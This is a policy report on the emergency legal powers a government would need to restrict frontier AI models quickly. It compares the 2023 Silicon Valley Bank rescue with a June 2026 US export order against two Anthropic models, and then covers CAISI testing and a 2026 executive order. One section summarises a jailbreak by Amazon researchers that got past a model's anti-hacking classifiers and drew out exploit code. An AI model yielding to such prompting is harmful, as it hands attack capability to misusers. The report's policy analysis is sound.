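# Standing powers an AI regulator would need to act within days

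## What lets financial authorities act within days

A standing power is a legal power that legislators grant before a crisis, so that an official can use it without waiting for a new law. Financial regulators hold many of these powers, and can close a large bank on a Friday, take charge of it, and reopen it on Monday. Governments have much less practice with artificial intelligence, although a US order took two of the AI developer Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) raised the possibility that the federal government would need to quickly halt the development or deployment of a dangerous system. A year later, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still listed a suitable emergency response plan for the US government among its open research questions.

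The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Training a model means adjusting its weights, an enormous set of numbers, until it performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Legislators cannot easily write "most capable" into a statute, so they usually set a compute threshold, a number of training operations (for example, 10^26) above which a law applies to a model.

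Developers also use their models inside the company, including for AI research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) covers only systems available exclusively within the developing organization. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also includes publicly available models that do sensitive work inside the company. Internal use has the wider meaning here because a model sold to the public may run inside the company with fewer safeguards and with permission to start training runs.

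Officials must already have five things to act within days: legal authority, supervisors with access to information inside firms, money, technical staff, and established contact with the firms. US authorities used all five over one weekend in March 2023.

### The weekend of 10 to 12 March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, the sixteenth-largest bank in the United States, announced on Wednesday 8 March that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and needed new capital. The next day its depositors withdrew $42 billion within a few hours, as Liang (2023) testified for the Treasury. The bank expected requests to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday, which it could not meet.

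GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2023), a review by the US Congress's audit office, gives a timeline of what followed. California's bank regulator closed the bank at 11:15 on Friday morning and put the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, in control as receiver. The same day, FDIC staff moved the insured deposits to a new bank and listed 24 potential bidders.

Most of the deposits, however, were above the $250,000 insurance limit. The FDIC must normally deal with a failed bank at the least cost to its insurance fund, which can leave large depositors with losses. The statute's systemic risk exception lifts that rule when following it would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. The Treasury Secretary decides whether to use the exception, after consulting the President and receiving written recommendations from two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds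 of the board of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. On Sunday the Federal Reserve's board met at 1:30 pm, the FDIC's board voted soon after 5 pm, and the Secretary approved at 5:56 pm. The decision also covered Signature Bank, which New York's regulator had closed that day.

The same evening, the Federal Reserve announced emergency loans for other banks under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. That section permits such lending in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if the Treasury agrees. The Treasury pledged $25 billion to cover losses on the loans. The money for depositors came from the Deposit Insurance Fund, which banks pay into in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) puts the cost of covering the uninsured deposits at $16.7 billion, which the FDIC set out to recover through a levy on 110 banks.

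The Federal Reserve already had 15 full-time staff assigned to Silicon Valley Bank. According to a later GAO review, it and the FDIC also gathered information from market participants as the crisis unfolded. On Monday morning both failed banks opened under FDIC control.

### The five preconditions

A pre-authorized power here means a standing power to issue binding orders that stop or restrict an activity. It differs from a power to fine, though banking regulators have both, and GAO lists cease-and-desist orders and monetary penalties among their formal enforcement actions. A fine usually comes long after the conduct, and a rich company can pay it and carry on, whereas an order makes the conduct unlawful as soon as it takes effect. Even a power to stop an activity is too slow if hearings must come first, so some laws let officials issue a binding emergency order before the ordinary procedure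 is complete.

Each such power has a trigger, a finding or event that the law requires before anyone may use it. Congress gave the systemic risk exception a broad trigger and placed several of the checks after the decision. The Secretary must notify Congress within three days, and GAO must review the case. The Congressional Research Service attributes this breadth to the speed and unpredictability of financial crises, but warns that officials may step in before anyone has proved the need. Two mid-sized bank failures posed little danger in isolation, and other banks might have withstood the withdrawals without intervention. GAO later concluded that the decision to intervene likely helped prevent further instability, but no one can test what would have happened otherwise. An official who restricts an AI model before it has harmed anyone would face the same doubt about whether the action was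 needed, with less evidence to show that it was.

An embedded supervisor is an official, or someone acting for officials, who has continuing access to a company's staff, systems and records. The Federal Reserve calls this work continuous monitoring when it supervises large banks. Its staff meet managers and read the bank's own risk reports on a regular schedule, and at other times as needed. *Bank Oversight* (Barr, 2023) contrasts this with smaller banks, whose supervisors engage with them quarterly.

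A periodic report gives officials much less. California requires frontier developers to send quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not specify what information about those deployments a developer must disclose. The developer therefore chooses what to say, and a summary sent at the end of March cannot cover a model that becomes useful in April. By contrast, Kwon and Casper note that US nuclear inspectors work on site, with real-time access to monitoring data.

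Silicon Valley Bank also shows that supervisors with access to a bank do not always act quickly. Its supervisors had 31 open findings against it at the end of 2022. They had begun work on an enforcement agreement in August 2022 but still had only a draft when the bank failed seven months later. Part of the delay came from an asset threshold. The bank crossed $100 billion and moved to a stricter supervisory programme in February 2021, but the Federal Reserve planned and staffed the new team only afterwards, and the bank did not receive its first ratings under that programme until August 2022. A compute threshold could cause the same delay if a regulator starts learning about a developer only after one of the developer's models crosses it.

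One precondition is money that officials can commit during an emergency without asking the legislature. An agency's operating budget, which pays for salaries, examinations and offices, rarely has room for emergency spending. The FDIC's *Annual Report 2022* lists an insurance fund of $128.2 billion at the end of that year and an operating budget of $2.41 billion for 2023. An AI regulator with a generous annual budget might still be unable to rent a large block of computing power at short notice.

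The fourth precondition is technical staff who already work for the government, or under contract to it, and can judge the evidence for themselves. The number of authorized posts is a poor measure of this capacity because posts can stay vacant. The Federal Reserve approved a team of 20 for Silicon Valley Bank in June 2021 and had filled 15 of the posts by December 2022. Staff also need experience with the kind of firm they examine. Before the bank moved to a different supervisory programme, its examiners generally came from a pool that dealt with community and regional banks, and the Federal Reserve concluded that they may have lacked experience with institutions of its size and complexity. For AI, the equivalent staff would be able to read the records of a training run and design a test for a model they have never seen.

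Contact is the simplest of the five to arrange, but paperwork is easily mistaken for it. Established contact means that named people on each side know one another, have a secure way to talk, and can get an answer from someone with authority. The Federal Reserve designates a central point of contact for each regional bank it supervises. When Silicon Valley Bank began to fail on the Thursday evening, the heads of the Treasury, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve talked that night. The bank's official plan for its own failure was less useful. It was the bank's first, filed only in December 2022, and the FDIC was still reviewing it. GAO reports that the plan named no potential acquirers for the whole bank.

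### What acting would mean for AI

Closing a bank is a single, familiar measure with a settled procedure, whereas officials who wanted to act on a frontier model would have to choose among several measures that require different things of the government.

| Action | What officials would order | What it takes besides the order |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain information | The developer hands over test results, records of use and the locations of its computers | Staff who can interpret the material |
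| Test the model | Government testers get access to it | Specialists, computing power and a secure workplace, all of which cost money |
| Restrict release | The developer keeps the model off the market or withdraws access | Very little, since outsiders can see whether the company complies |
| Restrict internal use or training | The developer stops some or all work with the model, or pauses a training run | A view inside the company, to check compliance |
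| Secure the weights | The developer limits the number of copies and the people who can reach them | Security inspectors, and money if the state provides guards or storage |

Obtaining information, restricting release, and restricting internal use or training require only an order. The government does not have to buy anything, and the developer bears the cost of complying. Staff must still read the documents and check that work has stopped, but an operating budget can cover their salaries. The government must pay for testing unless the developer supplies the computing power, in which case the government also relies on the developer's account of how the equipment works. Officials can order a company to lock down access to the model weights at its own expense, but protecting them from a capable foreign intelligence service may require facilities that the company does not have.

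The largest sum in the banking example has no direct counterpart in AI. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors had claims that somebody had to pay on Monday, but a company that stops using an unreleased model creates no such claims. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or power companies already depend on could be expensive, because they might need a substitute at once. Some measures also come too late whatever the budget. For example, a regulator cannot recall the copies of a model's weights once the developer has published them.

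Governments already test some advanced AI models by agreement with the companies. The safety institutes that do this are government bodies, usually without any power to give orders. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave the American institute, CAISI, and the British one, AISI, access to non-public versions of their safety filters. The institutes found weaknesses, and the companies used those findings to strengthen the filters. Such agreements provide staff and contact with companies, but officials can't compel a company that refuses.

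If a company refused an order or could no longer carry it out, officials would have to act on the computers directly. *AI Emergency Preparedness* suggests working out in advance what that would require, such as knowing where major data centres are and being able to shut one down quickly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) grades responses by severity. For accidents, the scale starts with automatic kill switches, then moves to emergency shutdowns by regulators, emergency controls on computing power, and finally shutdowns across several countries. Gruetzemacher likens these measures to the automatic halts that stop trading on a stock exchange, and argues that governments could set them up now with relatively little political difficulty. The framework deliberately leaves out how officials would detect and verify an incident, though an order in the first few days would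 depend on both.

### The test case

Suppose a developer tells its government on a Monday that an unreleased model, used only inside the company, is sharply speeding up the company's own AI research. Officials want the model restricted by Friday. Who could order this, what would they have to find first, and how soon could they act, under current law in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China, and under each bill that would change it?

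The scenario goes only slightly beyond what developers have already reported. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic used its Mythos model widely inside the company during the later stages of development, and estimated that a preview version produced an average fourfold gain in staff productivity. A ban on release would accomplish nothing in such a case, because the company is not releasing anything. Officials would have to restrict internal use and probably secure the weights, and they would need enough information to know whether either step was justified.

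Who could give the order depends partly on how the law uses the word "deploy". Many rules for AI apply when a company "deploys" a model, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that in most cases the term could be read to cover more than public or commercial release. That broader reading is some help to a regulator with months to argue for it. A government lawyer who has to approve an order within days will want the statute to mention internal use explicitly, and will also check that it lets the regulator stop that use, not just demand a report on it.

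The finding is harder to make here because no one has been injured, no system has broken down, and the developer may have kept every promise it made. A trigger that requires actual harm or a breach of the rules would not be met, so officials would need one that lets them act on a forecast. The developer would hold most of the evidence for that forecast. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) proposes that developers announce in advance which capabilities would trigger a heightened response and which security measures would follow. An agreed list could spare officials an argument about what counts as dangerous when they have only days to act, though they would still have to establish that the model had reached the threshold.

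The case is also easier for the government than it might have been, because the developer volunteers the warning. AI has no equivalent of a bank run to show officials that a crisis has begun. Users and journalists notice what a released model does, but Kwon and Casper observe that internal use produces no such signals. They add that regulators face a circular problem, because they need information that only oversight could compel.

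In March 2023, US authorities had from Thursday evening, when the Federal Reserve warned the FDIC, until Monday morning, when the banks reopened. They spent that time applying powers they already held to a bank they already supervised. An AI regulator that first had to find a legal basis, recruit testers and negotiate access would probably not manage to issue an order in the same time.

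## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order against two frontier models about a day after senior officials received a warning. Because there was no AI statute, officials relied on export control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign adversaries. The controls lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether they were lawful.

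### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen conversations) to block help with hacking. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past such safeguards.

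Officials already distrusted Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over who could use Mythos. Anthropic had told officials that it was adding about 50 organizations to the 111 they had approved, and officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The White House had first threatened such controls a couple of weeks earlier, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The June order came quickly partly because officials had already settled on export controls.

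On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a scheduled call with White House officials about another subject. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had just jailbroken Fable and told Anthropic. Jassy reportedly mentioned the jailbreak on the call, and the officials suggested taking it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

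An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said a 1 pm call gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 pm, users everywhere had lost access.

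Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models to any destination abroad or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so any session might have been a violation. Because the requirement took effect immediately and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, the company cut off everyone.

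Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that a complete shutdown may also have suited Anthropic politically. Either way, the worldwide effect depended on Anthropic's lack of nationality checks. A developer with such checks could comply with an identical letter by blocking foreigners and continuing to serve Americans.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

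Senior technical staff from Anthropic had reached Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled and the controls were still in place. Two days later, four members of the House of Representatives from both parties wrote to Lutnick asking for the order's legal basis, the technical evidence and the criteria for lifting the controls. In the letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem beforehand.

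On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 again to a list of approved organizations, and to foreign employees of both those organizations and Anthropic, according to the letter as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The order still covered Fable until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew it entirely. Fable returned to users the next day.

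Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, lists three commitments by Anthropic that the withdrawal letter recorded: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for model releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter contained no criteria for reimposing them and no provision for a hearing or an appeal.

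### How serious was the jailbreak, and did Anthropic refuse to act?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a White House official who said the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof".

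Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit code. The security executive Katie Moussouris, who saw the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI tested the original and improved versions of Fable's safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

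The public evidence favours Anthropic on this point, but most of it comes from Anthropic or from people it showed the report to. Anthropic's comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers extracted, and a determined attacker might have taken the same method further. The jailbreak doesn't easily explain the whole order, because Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to vetted users. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* suggests another motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used Mythos.

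The two sides' accounts of the alleged refusal overlap a good deal. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Politico reported that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and that Bessent called this a "bad decision". Anthropic's side complains of a 90-minute deadline and missing details. So officials asked before sending the letter, and Anthropic had not complied by the time it came. Whether that counts as a refusal depends on how much evidence a company may demand before taking down a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and no law set a standard for that.

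Anthropic formally objected to the lack of this procedure. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In an essay earlier that month, Amodei had called for a blocking power based on third-party assessments, with protection against political favouritism.

A fair process can be quick. When US authorities rescued depositors in March 2023, the law required agreement from several officials beforehand and an outside audit afterwards. Lutnick's order ran "until further notice", and the letter gave no reasons that an auditor could have examined.

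### How an "is informed" letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over exports of civilian technology with military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises this authority through the Export Administration Regulations. Agencies usually add a control by publishing a rule and inviting comments, which takes months. BIS can avoid this delay by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for specified transactions. The requirement takes effect at once.

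BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was new. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters do not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, S&P Global (2026) reported.

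Lutnick cited two provisions. One, 15 CFR 744.22, allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to require a licence when it finds an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a military-intelligence use or user connected with certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS doesn't have to prove that harm has occurred, so the provision is well suited to an emergency. But its scope is narrow. BIS defines a military-intelligence use as work on listed military items that supports an intelligence organization of a country's armed forces. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) acknowledges that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding some factual basis, but identifies no precedent for using the provision to restrict every foreign person regardless of country.

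The same regulation creates a presumption that BIS will deny any licence application. Anthropic could apply, according to the letter, but its realistic way to bring the models back online was to persuade Lutnick to change the order.

The other provision is a statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which authorizes interim controls on emerging technology and expressly mentions "informing a person that a license is required for export". But the text, as FindLaw reproduces it, applies only to technology the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process. If it had not, the statute gave the order little support.

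Both provisions apply to exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. For example, a chip designer who shows restricted plans to a Chinese colleague in California has, under the rule, exported them to China. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

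### Is using a hosted model an export?

Fable users send prompts to a server and get replies, while the weights stay with the developer or its cloud provider. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that these users receive no controlled technology, because they never see the model's weights, design or source code.

BIS's past positions support this. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that the industry has relied on and that BIS still had on its website in June. In the 2009 opinion, as quoted by the software industry association BSA (2023), BIS advised that providing computing capacity is not subject to the regulations because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. The 2014 opinion extended this reasoning to software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives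 passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

Commerce would probably answer that access to a model can amount to possession of it, because a rival can send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process known as distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the essay in the Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing a program's readable source code from the object code that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. BIS also said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

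Rozenshtein suggests the government could instead argue that a reply that helped someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled "technology", because the regulations define the term to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. This would justify a ban on certain outputs more easily than a ban on the whole model, but Lutnick's letter named the models. To defend a complete ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous replies from the rest, which was the point the two sides disputed.

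As applied to ordinary users, then, the order relied on a very broad reading of the law. Its legal basis was stronger for foreign employees who handled the weights, since weights are the technology itself.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington to overturn the directive, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Commerce can therefore send the same kind of letter again with no court ruling against it. The company that receives it would have to comply while it challenged the order in court, and a short order may end before a judge decides whether it was lawful.

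### Other laws the government might borrow

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the President wide control over dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, once the President declares a national emergency. Its clear advantage over export law is that the government would not need to call remote access an export, since the Treasury already uses IEEPA to restrict some cloud services to Russia.

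Its main drawback is the Berman Amendment, which bars the President from using IEEPA to control "informational materials", a category that includes publications and films. A language model's replies are mostly text, and Legion argued that the exemption protected Fable. The same limit applies to part of export law, although the Harvard essay treats export law as free of it. Section 4817 bars Commerce from using its emerging-technology power on anything the IEEPA exemptions cover, so Legion's argument would also threaten one of the two grounds for the June letter. IEEPA also has no direct equivalent of a private letter to a single company, and the existing emergency order on information technology concerns imports.

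The Defense Department had already used a different kind of law against Anthropic. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, Gulf Times reported. The designation kept Anthropic's models out of the armed forces and contractors' work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged it in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

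The rulings so far conflict. In California, Judge Rita Lin first suspended the measures and then ruled against them in August (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models could be a security risk.

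These statutes govern what the government and its contractors buy. A designation can cost a developer substantial revenue, but the developer can still train the model, use it internally and sell it to everyone else. The California case also shows the risk of acting hastily against a company that officials have quarrelled with, since Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Sacks denied that the June order was connected to the Pentagon dispute, but Hegseth celebrated the order in a public post that a lawyer for Anthropic could have quoted in court.

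### The five preconditions in June 2026

| Precondition | In place? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-authorized power | In part | A binding letter worked within five hours, on doubtful legal grounds |
| Supervisors with a view inside the firm | No | Officials learned of the jailbreak from Amazon |
| Money | Hardly tested | Anthropic and its customers bore the cost of the shutdown |
| Technical staff | In part | The NSA looked at Amazon's findings; CAISI tested the safeguards |
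| Established contact | In part | Cabinet members could reach Amodei, but relations were poor |

The weakest part of the response was how officials got their information. Government testers had worked on Fable's safeguards before the launch, with Anthropic's cooperation, but none had the continuing access that bank examiners have. Officials got the warning from Jassy, an investor's chief executive, on a call about something else. If he had not raised it, they might have heard of it only from the other companies that called, or from Anthropic.

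The technical staff are harder to judge. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence by the night of the order. The government had capable testers, but a company could not tell from the order whether they had reached a conclusion before Lutnick signed it.

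Anthropic and the administration had contact at the highest level, but it worked badly. Amodei took the officials' call about an hour and 15 minutes after they first tried to reach him, according to Digital Today's summary of Politico's reporting. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the two sides seemed to "speak in different languages". Later, people who could discuss the safeguards in detail talked daily, and Lutnick addressed the letters that eased and ended the controls to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. A regulator would want that kind of working relationship in place before an emergency.

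### An export order in the test case

BIS could send a letter by Friday about a model that only the developer's own staff use. Its lawyers would have trouble showing that the legal trigger had been met, because a warning about faster AI research does not identify any foreign military intelligence service. They could argue that such a model would be an obvious target for Chinese spies, creating an unacceptable risk of diversion. The order would then rest on the danger of theft, even if officials worried more about what the developer was doing with the model.

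The letter could stop the company from sending the weights to a data centre abroad without a licence. It could also cover foreign employees in the United States who work with the weights, under the deemed-export rule. For foreign staff who only type prompts into the model, the government would face the same dispute about remote access as in June.

American employees could carry on. Lutnick's letter uses the phrase "transfer (in-country)", which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) limits to changes of use or user within the same foreign country, so it doesn't cover a handover between two colleagues in San Francisco. The Export Control Reform Act does allow some control over what Americans do, but the rules implementing those controls concern work connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and foreign military intelligence services,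 along with a few related facilities (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021). An American company's use of its own model for AI research at home falls outside that list.

The accident that made the June order so sweeping would also be unlikely to happen again. Anthropic shut out Americans because it could not tell which of its users were foreign. An employer can establish the nationality of its own staff, remove the foreign ones from the project and continue with the rest. Removing them might slow the work considerably, since many of Anthropic's researchers come from abroad, and Rozenshtein warns that it could also exclude the people best able to fix the problem. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos controls after two weeks.

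Commerce could still threaten to restrict the developer's public models unless the company pauses its internal one. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the July hearing that BIS can restrict the models of developers who bypass the government's voluntary review process. A company that depends on sales might agree within days, but one that expects its internal model to be worth more than all its current products could give up its foreign customers and continue the research.

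## CAISI and the voluntary US framework for frontier models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main tester of frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic the June export order, but CAISI itself has no power to give orders and tests models by agreement with their developers.

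### From a reporting duty to voluntary testing

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. That October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which for a time required frontier developers to report to the government. The requirement was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information. A company developing a model with more than 10^26 training operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and how the model had performed in safety tests. The rest of the order relied heavily on voluntary commitments, according to CGTN (2026).

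Officials could have used the duty to learn about a model while it was still in training, whether or not the company meant to sell it, but not to stop the work. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Federal policy has since relied largely on voluntary testing and agencies' existing powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

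The new administration kept the institute but renamed it CAISI in 2025. The administration changed the name again in autumn 2026, around the time Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order under the heading of an era of super intelligence. The institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISI is still the more familiar name.

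CAISI has a weak legal basis. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) attributes its role to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who designated it the industry's primary government contact for testing commercial AI. A later Secretary could presumably change that role without Congress. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary for AI Security.

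### What developers show the testers

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in 2024, promising access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The two older agreements have been renegotiated and remain in effect, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

By that May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities, where officials can use secret information about weapons or hacking methods.

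This access is useful but narrower than a bank examiner's. NIST describes access to models but does not mention a right to read company records, interview staff or watch a training run. A tester can establish that a model is good at finding software flaws and still not know how many copies the developer is running or what it is using them for. The developer also decides when to hand over a model, and could use it internally for months first.

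### Mythos Preview and Executive Order 14409

The US administration had put rapid innovation first until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organizations, to help them secure their software. The announcement alarmed the administration, and within weeks officials were considering an order on the review of new models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) later found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

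Trump called off a planned signing on 21 May, worried that the draft executive order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The Next Web describes the draft as requiring a 90-day review before release, while IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, describes 90 days of voluntary review. Trump signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

Section 3 of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) deals with frontier models. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for reviewing such models.

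| Officials | Role under section 3 |
|---|---|
| Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA | Lead the work on the benchmark and the framework |
| Director of the NSA | Makes the final determination on covered models |
| National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser | Advise on the framework and on the NSA's determination |
| Commerce, through the director of NIST | Advises; the order does not mention CAISI |

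The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) drew attention to the NSA's role, since an intelligence agency makes the decision instead of a civilian body such as NIST. A developer can check its model against a compute threshold by counting its own training operations, but it has to ask whether the model meets this definition because the hacking test is secret. The definition would also exclude a model that was superb at AI research or biology but mediocre at hacking.

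Developers who take part give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". Many news reports shortened this to 30 days before public release, but the actual wording also covers a model, such as Mythos Preview, that goes only to vetted organizations. Because the period is counted back from a planned release, the access period never begins for a model that a developer keeps entirely to itself.

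Section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause covers developing models as well as releasing them, so officials could not cite the order to halt a training run. But it does not prevent them from using other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' statutory powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick used export law to restrict Anthropic's models.

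The order came with no new money. The Congressional Research Service says the review could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the definition is too narrow, or 30 days is too short.

### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

The government made its first request under the new policy in late June, before the framework existed. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, wanted OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

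OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026).

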